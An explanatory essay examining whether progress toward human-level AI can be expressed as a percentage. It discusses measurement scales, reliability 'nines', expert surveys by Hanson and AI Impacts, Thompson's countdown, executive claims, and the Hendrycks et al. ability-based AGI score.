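# Can progress toward human-level AI be measured as a fraction of the distance covered?

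## What a percentage of the way to human-level AI would mean

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that matches people across the range of their cognitive abilities, such as reasoning, memory, learning, language and perception. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means the same thing, although some companies and researchers define it differently. People who follow the field often describe progress toward human-level AI as a percentage, saying that AI is halfway there, or 80% of the way, or has hardly started.

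Two published scores for OpenAI's model GPT-5 give some reason to doubt that such a percentage can mean anything definite. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) scored the model on ten human abilities and put it at 57% of AGI (58% in some versions of the calculation). *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) combined the same ten scores with a different formula and got 24%.

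Behind any percentage of this kind there is a small piece of arithmetic, which people rarely write down. Call the starting level A, the present level B and the human level C. Then:

$$\text{fraction covered} = \frac{B - A}{C - A}$$

A hiker who started at 200 metres and is now at 800, on the way to a summit at 1,000, has climbed 600 of 800 metres, or 75%. We can calculate this percentage because we know how high the summit is and a metre is the same length all the way up. It isn't obvious that AI progress has a known endpoint, or a unit that stays the same size along the way.

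### Where the end point lies

C, the end point, is the level that counts as human. Hendrycks and colleagues set it at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of one well-educated adult, not the pooled knowledge of all such adults, and they leave out motor skills and touch. OpenAI's charter, as quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, has a different end point: autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". No single educated adult can do that, since a good accountant, for example, usually can't design a bridge or remove an appendix. A machine could therefore reach 100% on the first definition and still be well short of the second. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this, saying that their definition concerns human-level AI and not "economy-level" AI.

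A stricter version of the economic definition covers all work instead of most work. Forecasts then depend on whether work is divided into tasks or occupations. In surveys, AI researchers give much earlier dates for machines that can do every task than for machines that can take over every occupation, even though an occupation seems to be little more than a bundle of tasks.

The end point also changes over time. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world once it became clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean the ability to do what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Removing physical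 tasks such as greasing a car from the definition raises the fraction covered, even if no machine has improved.

Even after the abilities are settled, somebody has to choose which people to compare AI with. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) objects that "human level" often means the average of whoever was easy to recruit, such as graduate students or online workers. One example is GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions on which experts in the subject average about 70% and leading models had already reached 85 to 88%. On that test the models were past C. But the paper also cites evaluations of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks, in which the best agents reached only 50 to 70% of human performance. Both results can be correct because they concern different tasks and different people.

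### What kind of scale the fraction needs

Even if everyone agreed on C, it would have to be on the same scale as A and B, and that scale would have to be the right kind. In the 1940s, the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how their numbers can be changed without losing information, and *Measurement in Science* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives standard examples of each type.

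An ordinal scale records the order of things but not the size of the gaps between them. The Mohs scale of mineral hardness, for example, puts talc at 1, quartz at 7 and diamond at 10. On these numbers, quartz is 67% of the way from talc to diamond, since (7 − 1)/(10 − 1) is 67%. But geologists could renumber diamond as 40 and the scale would be just as accurate, with quartz now 15% of the way.

On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, equal differences in score stand for equal differences in the thing measured. Water that started at 20°C and has reached 80°C has covered 60 of the 80 degrees to boiling, or 75%. In Fahrenheit it has covered 108 of 144 degrees, also 75%. Changing units in this way turns every reading x into ax + b, where a and b are constants. The b cancels when one level is subtracted from another, and the a cancels in the division. The scale doesn't need a true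 zero, as Kelvin has, because the fraction measures distance from the starting level, A.

Switching from a linear to a logarithmic scale changes the fraction. On a logarithmic scale, equal steps stand for equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100. Suppose some quantity started at 1, is now at 100 and has to reach 1,000. On the linear scale it has covered 99 of 999 units, or about 10%. On the logarithmic scale it has covered two of three steps, or 67%. Both scales put everything in the same order, and Stevens came to recognise linear and logarithmic interval scales as separate types. The fraction formula doesn't determine which scale to use.

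Many of the measures people use to compare AI systems are closer to the Mohs scale, which only ranks minerals by hardness, than to Celsius, which has equal units. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) gives the example of a leaderboard, which shows that one model is better than another but not by how much. The levels of AGI that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023 have the same limitation. There are five steps from "No AI" through Emerging, Competent, Expert and Virtuoso to Superhuman, but moving up one step does not mean covering a fifth of the distance.

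Item response theory, a statistical method from the study of human exams, uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate an ability for each test-taker and a difficulty for each question. Perrier lists a capability score of this kind as a hypothetical interval scale for AI. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes a dispute over whether such scores form an interval scale. Some researchers hold that statements about the odds of success ("twice the odds of answering correctly") give the scores meaningful intervals or ratios. Others reply that stretching or squeezing the fitted scale in any way that keeps the order would produce an equally valid model. The second group seems to have the stronger argument when the goal is to compute a fraction, because the fraction depends on the climb from 10 to 20 being as big as the climb from 20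 to 30, and a good fit to the test data can't show that it is.

Perrier also raises the more basic problem that a single line might not exist. If one system is better at mathematics and another at remembering last week's conversation, neither is simply ahead. B is a single number only once someone has decided how far strength in one ability can make up for failure in another. GPT-5 scored 57% on an average, which lets strengths make up for weaknesses, and 24% on a formula that mostly doesn't.

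### Counting successes and counting nines

The choice of scale matters even for a simple measure like a success rate. For example, a system might have started at 0% and now do a job correctly 90% of the time, when its users need 99.9%.

Counted in successes, the system has covered 90 of 99.9 percentage points, which is about 90% of the distance. It looks nearly finished.

Engineers who work on reliability often count in "nines" instead: 90% is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. The number of nines is the logarithm of the failure rate with its sign reversed:

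$$\text{nines} = -\log_{10}(\text{failure rate})$$

The system has made one of the three tenfold cuts in failures it needs, or 33%. It has gone from failing on every attempt to failing once in ten, and it still needs a hundredfold cut to reach once in a thousand.

The two counts also react very differently to a change in the end point. Raise the goal to 99.99% and the first fraction stays at about 90%, while the second drops to 25%. If someone insists on perfection, the first fraction is exactly 90% and the second is zero, since no finite number of nines adds up to 100%. (The starting level matters too. For a yes-or-no task where guessing gets 50%, it makes more sense to start from there, and the fractions become 80% and 26%.)

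Which count is better depends on what someone wants to know. For work with many steps, counting nines is arguably better. Suppose a job has 100 steps that must all go right, errors are independent, and nobody fixes them. A system that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about 3 such jobs in 100,000. At 99.9% per step, it will finish about 90 in 100.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who led the self-driving work at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, has given another reason to count nines. He told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that building a dependable product is a "march of nines" in which every nine takes the same amount of work. A demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine. By his estimate, his team got through two or three more in about five years at Tesla, and more remained. He also recalled thinking that self-driving was very close after a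 flawless ride around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car in about 2014. More than ten years later, he still didn't regard it as done.

If Karpathy is right, then nines form the scale on which equal distances take equal work, and 33% is the figure that a project manager should care about. But his evidence is an engineer's recollection of one project in one field. Patel reasonably objected that much of the time in self-driving went on basic perception and common sense, which today's large models already have, so the later nines might take less work elsewhere. Karpathy replied that he didn't know how much of that work the models really remove, and that language models still have many gaps. He also limited his claim to areas where failure has serious consequences, such as driving and production software. Many tasks aren't like that. For someone who only wants a rough first draft, 90% may be enough,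 in which case C is 90% and the system has already reached it.

The same split appears in attempts to place AI on a scale of human ability. Romero and colleagues grade questions by how rare it is for people to get them right. If p is the share of the world's population that would answer correctly, the level of the question is −log p to some base. With base 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a thousand can answer is at level 3. Now take a machine that copes with level 1, with level 3 as the goal. In levels it is a third of the way. In the share of humanity that it has outdone it stands at 90% on the way to 99.9%, and so it is nine tenths of the way. These are the numbers of the reliability example over again. (The levels themselves are softer than the formula makes them look. Nobody has tested the world's population, so Romero and colleagues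 use a language model to extrapolate from the groups that did sit the tests.)

### From a fraction to a date

Estimating when AI will reach human level from the fraction of the distance covered requires an assumption about the speed of future progress. The usual choice is linear extrapolation, which assumes that progress will continue at its average speed so far. If covering a fraction f took T years, the rest would take T(1 − f)/f years.

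Suppose the system in the reliability example took two years to reach 90%. It would reach 99.9% in less than three more months if its success rate kept rising linearly, but it would take four more years if the number of nines rose linearly instead.

The Human Genome Project had a much better scale than anything available for AI. Its goal was to read the roughly 3 billion bases of human DNA, which gave it a countable unit and a clear end point. Even so, its measured progress in 1998 depended on what was counted. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Passes Midpoint* (1998) announced that the 15-year effort, which began in 1990, was more than half over, but this referred to time. The sequencing teams had finished only about 6% of the human sequence, and linear extrapolation from 6% in eight years gives another 125 years of work.

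The genome project was finished around 2003. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil says the amount of genetic data collected doubled each year, and 6% is only about four doublings short of the whole. Counted in doublings from a single base, the project was 87% complete when it had sequenced 6% of the genome. Nobody could have predicted the finish from the 6% alone, without also knowing how fast sequencing capacity was growing and having some confidence that the growth would last five more years. Kurzweil adds that the finished sequence was only the beginning of the harder job of understanding the genome. By that measure, the project was nowhere near 100% complete in 2003.

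Claims about progress in AI seldom specify a scale, an end point and a speed. Patel repeated to Karpathy a remark that he attributes to Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), "If you got to the squirrel, you'd be most of the way to AGI." The scale can't be test scores, since a squirrel would score zero on an exam for well-educated adults. Sutton presumably means the difficulty of what remains to be discovered, for which nobody has a unit. It is also unclear whether the end point is one adult's abilities or the work of a whole economy, and how fast researchers would make the remaining progress after reaching squirrel-level AI. Without that speed, "most of the way" could mean five more years or fifty.

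## Asking researchers how far their field has come

The simplest way to estimate the fraction covered is to ask someone who has watched the field for a long time. Robin Hanson, an economist who did AI research at Lockheed and NASA from 1985 to 1993, began asking researchers this in 2012, after presenting a paper at a conference on probability methods in AI. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that the probability-related parts of AI had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few others at the conference who had been in the field as long roughly agreed.

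The demonstration that impressed Hanson most there was a program that wrote sentences about simple videos. Human judges rated 2,247 video-sentence pairs. They found the sentence true of the video in 27% of the pairs and thought it described something important in 8%. Hanson considered this a good result on a very hard problem.

Over the next five years he put the same question to experts he met at workshops and talks. Nearly all answered for their own subfield, and many also said whether progress was speeding up.

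Hanson asked about each field as people had conceived of it twenty years earlier. In hindsight, one can always define a field around an area of great progress, but that field would then be in the survey because of its success. If he asked in 2026 about "chatbots that write code", for example, researchers would report great progress, because hardly anyone would call that a field if it had made little.

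### From 5% to 380 years

If progress is linear, a field that has covered a fraction f of the distance in t years needs another t(1/f − 1) years to cover the rest. A field that has covered 5% in 20 years would need another 20 × 19 = 380 years. With 10% covered it would need 180, and with 20% it would need 80. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and possibly many centuries.

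The table lists the individual answers from Hanson's post and from *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research project that studies the future of AI. The last column shows the result of applying the formula to each answer, counting from the year Hanson recorded it.

| Year | Expert | Field | Covered in 20 years | Speed | Years left at constant speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | Steady | 380 |
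| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | Steady | 180 |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | – | Over 1,980 |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | – | 80 |
| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | – | 0 |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Rising | Over 1,980 |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | Falling | 380 |
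| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Falling | 180 |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | – | 380 |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Rising | 380 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Rising | 180 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | – | 0 |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Rising | 380 |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | – | Over 3,980 |

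Constraint satisfaction means finding a solution that follows every rule on a list, as in drawing up a timetable. Computers are naturally good at this, and Faltings said they had passed human ability twenty years before he answered.

These are casual answers from people whom Hanson happened to meet, and small differences between them greatly change the estimated time remaining. An answer of 4% implies 480 more years and an answer of 6% implies 313, but probably no one can tell 4% from 6% by feel.

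The answers also don't establish when AI as a whole would reach human level. If that requires every field on the list to reach human level, the wait is about 4,000 years, the figure for the slowest field. If a few fast fields are enough, the wait could be short. AI Impacts assumes in its calculations that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level, and acknowledges that this is a simplification.

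### What acceleration does to the estimate

The 380-year estimate assumes constant speed. Suppose instead that the speed doubles every five years, and call the distance covered in the first five years one unit. The next three five-year periods add 2, 4 and 8 units, for a total of 15 units in twenty years. If those 15 units are 5% of the whole distance, the whole distance is 300 units.

The four periods after that add 16, 32, 64 and 128 units, bringing the total to 255. By then the field is moving fast enough to cover the last 45 units in about 14 months. With the same 5% covered, about 21 years therefore remain.

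For any doubling time d, the general formula is:

$$\text{remaining years} = d \, \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{2^{t/d} - 1}{f}\right) - t$$

If the rate of progress doubles every ten years, 39 years remain, and if it doubles every twenty, 68 remain. In the twenty-year case, the field covers about 2.1% of the distance in its first decade and 2.9% in its second. An expert could easily look back on those two decades and report no acceleration, but linear extrapolation would be wrong by more than 300 years.

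Deceleration matters just as much. If a field covers 5% of the distance in twenty years and its speed then halves every twenty years, it adds at most 2.5%, then 1.25%, and so on, and never gets beyond 10%. Meese reported 5% and a noticeable slowdown, which would fit a field that never reaches human-level performance.

Of the nine Hanson respondents who commented on the speed of progress, four thought it was increasing, three thought it was steady and two thought it was slowing. Kelley and Legault, who both said 5%, had seen acceleration only in the last few years, so for them the twenty-year average no longer reflected the current speed.

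### The 2016 survey

AI Impacts put a similar question to machine-learning researchers in its 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. Respondents named the research area they had worked in longest and said how many years they had worked in it. They then estimated how far the area had come since they started, as a fraction of the distance from that starting point to software with "roughly human level abilities at the tasks studied in this area".

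The end point is narrower than human-level AI, since C covers only the tasks that the area studies.

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* explains how AI Impacts converted the answers into dates. The project divided each respondent's years in the area by the fraction of the distance covered in that time, then subtracted those years. It subtracted four more because the answers came from 2016 and it was counting from 2020. For example, if a researcher had seen 20% of the distance covered in ten years, the estimate would be 50 − 10 − 4 = 36 years from 2020.

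| Group | Answers | Median years from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| All usable answers, 2016 survey | 107 | 36 |
| Under 10 years in the subfield | 69 | 24 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 |
| Answered for machine learning as a whole | 69 | 32 |
| Answered for a narrower subfield | 70 | 44 |
| Hanson's sample | about 15 people | 372 |

A 5% answer given in 2012 implies another 380 years, or 372 counting from 2020, which is the figure for Hanson's sample. The 2016 survey's median of 36 years is about a tenth of that and corresponds to 2056. When AI Impacts asked directly for a date in the same survey, the median answer to one version of the question was also 2056, although other versions gave less consistent results.

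Experience explains part of the gap. Hanson asked only people with twenty years in a field, and the eight such people in the 2016 survey had a median of 142 years. Eight is a very small group, but in the larger groups too, human-level ability seemed further away the longer people had worked in a field.

AI Impacts suggests two explanations. Most of the progress may have been recent, so newcomers saw only the fast years, or newcomers may overrate the progress they have seen. The example with the five-year doubling time illustrates the first explanation. A researcher who joined twenty years ago has seen the field cover 15 units and extrapolates to 380 more years. A colleague who joined five years ago has seen it cover 8 units and extrapolates to 178 more years. They agree about the state of the field and the location of the goal, and both estimates are far above the true answer of 21 years.

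However, acceleration at that pace creates a gap of about two to one, and the gap between 142 and 24 years is much wider. Some of the rest may come from newcomers' enthusiasm or from differences between the subfields that new and experienced researchers work in.

Sixty-seven percent of all respondents said progress in their area was accelerating. If they were right and the acceleration continued, all of the medians are too long.

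AI Impacts left out answers of 100% or more, which left 107 of 111. It wanted to know how much progress remained in fields below human level, and the formula gives fields at or past that level zero or negative years to go. But if human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level, the finished fields should count toward the median. Adding back the four finished fields would move the median only two places down the ranking, so leaving them out probably made little difference in 2016. It would matter more in a list like Hanson's, where two of the fourteen answers describe a field that has already passed human level.

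Human-level performance came out twelve years nearer for machine learning as a whole than for its parts, which is odd. If reaching human level in machine learning means reaching it in vision, speech, robotics and the rest, the whole field can't get there before the typical part does. Different people may have answered for the whole and for the parts, so no respondent necessarily contradicted themselves. Perhaps someone who answers for machine learning thinks of its famous successes, while someone who answers for robotics thinks of a robot's recent failures. The two groups also add up to 139 answers, more than the 107 in the whole sample, and AI Impacts doesn't explain why, so the exact size of the gap deserves little weight.

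### The computing power that 372 years would bring

One objection to the long estimates is that the extrapolation behind them implies an absurd increase in computing power. Linear extrapolation assumes that past trends continue, and in the twenty years before 2012, the computing power available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold. If it kept growing at that rate for another 372 years, or 18.6 such periods, it would increase by a factor of about 10^56 (1,000 to the power of 18.6).

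A more careful calculation separates price from spending. If the price of computation keeps falling tenfold every 7.7 years, a dollar will buy about 10^48 times as much after 372 years. If the world economy keeps growing at 3.5% a year, there will also be roughly 10^5 times as much money to spend. Together, these increase the computation that can be bought by a factor of 10^53. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about 10^23 arithmetic operations to train, so the largest training run in 2392 would take about 10^76.

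Physics rules out 10^76 operations, at least on Earth with ordinary computers. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At room temperature, all the sunlight that has ever fallen on the Earth would be enough for roughly 10^55 erasures. Evolution produced human brains with no more energy than that, so human-level intelligence can't require 10^76 operations.

Defenders of this argument can accept the experts' 5% and say that the fraction covered grows faster as resources increase, so that the last 90% takes much less than nine times as long as the first 10%. Chimpanzees, for example, appeared after more than 99% of the history of life had passed, and their brains are more than a tenth the size of ours. Yet most people would rate a chimpanzee-level AI as much less than 90% of the way to human ability.

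The 372 years came from a small sample of Hanson's acquaintances, and other samples give far less absurd results. The 142 years from the experienced researchers in 2016 lead to about 10^43 operations, an enormous but not physically impossible number. The medians of a few decades still have a milder form of the same problem. During the 2010s, the computing power used for the largest training runs grew about tenfold a year, mainly because developers were spending more. Thirty years at that pace would mean a 10^30-fold increase, which nobody could pay for.

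A deeper reply is that computing power may not be what holds AI back. If researchers wouldn't know how to build a human-level system even with unlimited computers, then the 10^76 operations are just what happens to be available when they find the missing ideas. Hanson can't easily give this reply, because he has suggested that better algorithms come largely from better hardware, which lets researchers try more ideas. He also seems willing to accept that AI needs many more doublings of its inputs, and expects the economy to provide them faster in the future.

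The reductio refutes the assumption that 372 more years would be like the last twenty, but it is weaker as evidence that human-level AI will come soon. If growth in computing power hits a limit, progress could slow and the wait could be longer than 372 years. The case for a shorter wait depends on evolution having produced human-level intelligence with fewer resources, which shows that it can be done but not that researchers will soon find out how.

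### The old answers and the language systems of 2026

The old estimates are easiest to check for language. Cardie's estimate of 20% in twenty years is one percentage point a year, and continuing at that rate from 2013 would put natural language processing at 33% in 2026. Extending Kautz's estimate of 10% by 2016 in the same way gives only 15%. Peter Norvig, then at Google, told Hanson in 2014 that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years, but that there was still a long way to go in answering deeper questions.

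By March 2025, judges in a conversation test at the University of California, San Diego, were picking OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real person. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI demonstrated sixteen AI agents that divided up a research-level mathematics problem and assembled a possible proof. According to OpenAI's *the work now within reach*, the company's researchers now hand over so much of their work that their agents put in 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. That is the company's own measure, and it counts effort, not useful results. Even so, it would be surprising for a field at 15% or even 33% of human ability.

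Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expects AGI in 2028 or 2029 and names abilities that are still missing instead of giving a percentage. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* lists continuous learning, memory and consistent reasoning among them, and adds that current assistants lose track of information in long conversations and confidently give wrong answers. A linguist who cares most about deep understanding might still put the field well below 100%. Even so, the straight lines seem much too low.

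Cardie may still have been right in 2013. If 20% was correct then and the right figure in 2026 is 80%, language processing covered 60 points in thirteen years, more than four times its earlier speed, and only the extrapolation was wrong. The 20% figure may also have been too low because the remaining problems looked harder than they were. The later success of language models can't show which explanation is right, because nobody has a way to measure the distance without relying on someone's judgement.

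Robotic hands have made less progress. Extending Dollar's answer of under 1% in twenty years in a straight line to 2026 gives under 1.6%. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, announced in July 2026, succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, but only 36% of attempts to screw one in and 40% of attempts to seal a plastic bag. These results are probably also ahead of the straight line, consistent with the acceleration Dollar had already noticed, but they are well short of what most adults can do without thinking.

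### Percentages by personal judgement

The robot and conversation results above both appear in *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI* (Thompson, 2020–2026), the best-known running percentage. Alan Thompson, an Australian AI consultant and former chairman of Mensa's gifted families committee, raises the figure whenever he thinks something important has happened. It stood at 30% after GPT-3 in November 2020, 48% after GPT-4 in March 2023, 88% by the end of 2024, and 98% after Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026.

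Thompson publishes a reason for every increase but no formula. He added eight points for Gato, a 2022 DeepMind model that could play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. He added six for GPT-4 and one for GPT-4o.

Thompson does attach events to a few levels. Around 60% requires a physical body controlled by a large language model, and around 80% requires passing a test proposed by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine enters an unfamiliar house and makes a cup of coffee. The count passed 80% in September 2024 because of o1, an OpenAI model that did very well on written exams. In the same month Thompson recorded a humanoid robot making coffee in an unfamiliar house, but he didn't change the count because of it.

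The end point is also unclear because Thompson describes two very different goals. He wants AGI to match the median human, including in physical tasks, but his longer definition requires a machine to understand the world as well as "any human, in practically every field". He notes that screwing in a bulb 36% of the time is below median human reliability and that no machine has passed his test of assembling IKEA furniture. It is hard to see how a machine that can't yet assemble furniture is 98% of the way to matching the median human in everything.

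The count rose by 24 points during 2024, but by only four between April 2025 and July 2026. This is probably because Thompson had used up most of his scale, and each new advance had to fit into the few points left. Few people who followed AI over that period would say that progress had slowed so much. In 2023 his readers fitted curves to the earlier percentages and predicted that the count would reach 100% in January 2025, July 2025, July 2026 or October 2026. It had not reached 100% by the first three of those dates.

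Thompson rejects the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, partly because it uses a well-educated adult as the standard and partly because it omits physical abilities. They scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 58%. He scored GPT-4 at 48% and o3, which he considers comparable to GPT-5, at 88%. Including physical abilities should make the goal harder to reach, since robots are behind language models, but his scores are higher. His lower human standard may explain some of the difference. The rest must come from how much credit he gives each advance, which is his own judgement.

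Personal judgements can also change quickly. Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AI agents were slop and would need another decade to work. Two months later, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he tried some new coding agents and wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. The tools had improved in between, so he may have been right both times. But a ten-year forecast that looks doubtful after two months is a poor basis for extrapolation.

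Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz around the beginning of April 2026 that he was "basically like 70-80% there". In the interview, published as *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he used his own definition of the goal, which was AI that can do almost any intellectual task a person does at a computer but is still uneven in its abilities. He said that deciding where to draw the line was more of a vibe than a science.

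Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we're to AGI*, contrasts this with the views of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models. In a talk before Brockman's interview, Marcus had argued that the mind has many parts that work in different ways, while language models rely on one. If he is right, a single percentage could hide the fact that some parts are missing entirely. Buntz also reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, believed AGI had already arrived, but by the modest standard of an agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. Huang put the chance of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

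In late August, TIME published Heath's interviews with OpenAI's leaders in *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (2026). Citing these interviews, Infobae reports that Mark Chen, the head of research, thought the company had come about 80% of the way to AGI. Infobae adds that this was an internal estimate, not based on a scientific measurement or any universal scale.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Huang also announced that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

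If OpenAI covered 75% of the distance to AGI between its founding in December 2015 and April 2026, the rest would take about three and a half years at the same rate. Brockman considered it covered after five months. Astra may have been a very large advance, or his idea of AGI may have moved closer to what the company had built. Chen's estimate of 80% appeared only eight days before the release, when OpenAI was already showing Astra to customers and reporters, so he and Brockman probably differed at least partly on what counts as AGI.

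## Scoring AI against a list of human abilities

Nobody else can check Thompson's estimate that AI is 98% of the way to AGI, or Brockman's estimate of 70 to 80%. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues tried to define the end point. They listed the abilities of a well-educated adult, broke each one into tasks that anyone can try on a model, and gave every task a fixed share of 100%. The paper's 33 authors include Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models.

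The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human cognitive abilities. Psychologists built it from more than a century of test results using factor analysis, a statistical technique that groups tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Almost all major intelligence tests given to one person at a time now follow the theory to some extent, though psychologists still argue about whether it explains intelligence or only sorts test scores.

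### From ten abilities to one number

Hendrycks and colleagues made each of ten broad abilities worth 10% of the total, then divided each ability's ten points among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has 4 points for induction (finding the rule behind some examples), 2 for deduction, 2 for theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe), 1 for planning and 1 for adapting to unstated rules. In one theory-of-mind question, Mary picks up a can of Pringles with mouldy chips inside at a supermarket and walks to the cashier, and the model has to judge whether she is likely to know about the mould. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction and none for adaptation, for a total of 7 out of 10.

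| Ability | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding documents, writing clearly, finding typos | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding information in mind and changing it | 2% | 4% |
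| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information from recent experience | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling things fluently without making them up | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

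The first version of the paper put GPT-5 at 58%, which is the figure that Thompson and Fourati use.

The paper describes tasks and gives sample questions, but it has no fixed set of questions that a computer can mark, so a person does the grading. AI companies sometimes train their models on material very close to a well-known test, and a human grader can respond by rewording the questions or finding better ones. But two graders can disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable. The score still depends on personal judgement, but that judgement is divided into dozens of small decisions. Someone who thinks 57% is too high can point to the line they would mark differently, which nobody can do with Brockman's 70 to 80%.

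The weights are also a judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally to favour breadth, and they say that other weights could be reasonable. If storing new memories were worth 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would have scored 44%. The weights within abilities are more surprising. Transcribing speech is worth 4 points, twice as much as deduction. The total also depends on how the abilities are divided. If the list had treated memory storage and retrieval as two halves of one ability, with nine abilities of equal weight, GPT-5 would have scored 61%.

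The end point, a score of 100%, means a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, which is more than a college degree guarantees. A graduate who has forgotten all their calculus would lose two points. Many educated adults would probably fall short of 100%, so the C in this fraction is higher than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests.

### Where the points came from

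GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4. Ten of those points came from seeing and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero because the graders judged that it couldn't handle images or sound. Another 17 came from reasoning, mathematics, and reading and writing. The scores for three of the ten abilities (storing memories, retrieving them, and speed) didn't change.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025, 29 months later. If the total score kept rising at the same rate, the missing 43 points would take about another 42 months, until early 2029. But 23 of those points belong to the three abilities that made no progress. If each ability is extrapolated separately, those three stay flat and the total never reaches 100%. The total score obscures this because quick gains in mathematics and hearing raise it even when other abilities don't improve.

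In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) looked at each gap separately. Adam Khoja is one of the 33 authors, and Laura Hiscott works for AI Frontiers, which published the article. They sorted possible advances by size into ordinary research and engineering, a "standard breakthrough" like the first reasoning models of 2024, and a paradigm shift like the pretrained transformer, the design behind today's language models. They expect ordinary research and engineering to close every gap except one.

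There is good evidence of progress on some gaps. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 43.8% in May 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8% in August 2025, while people average 88.9%. That is 60% of the distance from GPT-4o to the human average in 15 months. On MindCube, which tests whether a model can keep track of where things are in a space, the same two models went from 38.8% to 59.7%, still below the average person. GPT-5 made up answers to more than 30% of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, but Anthropic's Claude models did this much less often, so the problem seems at least partly solvable with known methods.

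The evidence is thinner for other gaps. IntPhys 2 tests whether models can tell if the events in a video are physically possible, and the best models did only slightly better than chance. Khoja and Hiscott wouldn't be surprised if ordinary engineering improved these scores a lot, because general progress tends to raise many scores at once. They may be right, but scores still this close to chance don't provide a trend to extrapolate.

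The exception is long-term memory storage, or continual learning. Developers freeze a model after training, so it learns nothing lasting from the people who use it. Khoja and Hiscott think solving this will need a standard breakthrough but probably not a paradigm shift. They base that view mainly on the attention large companies are giving the problem and on ideas that people such as Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, say are within reach.

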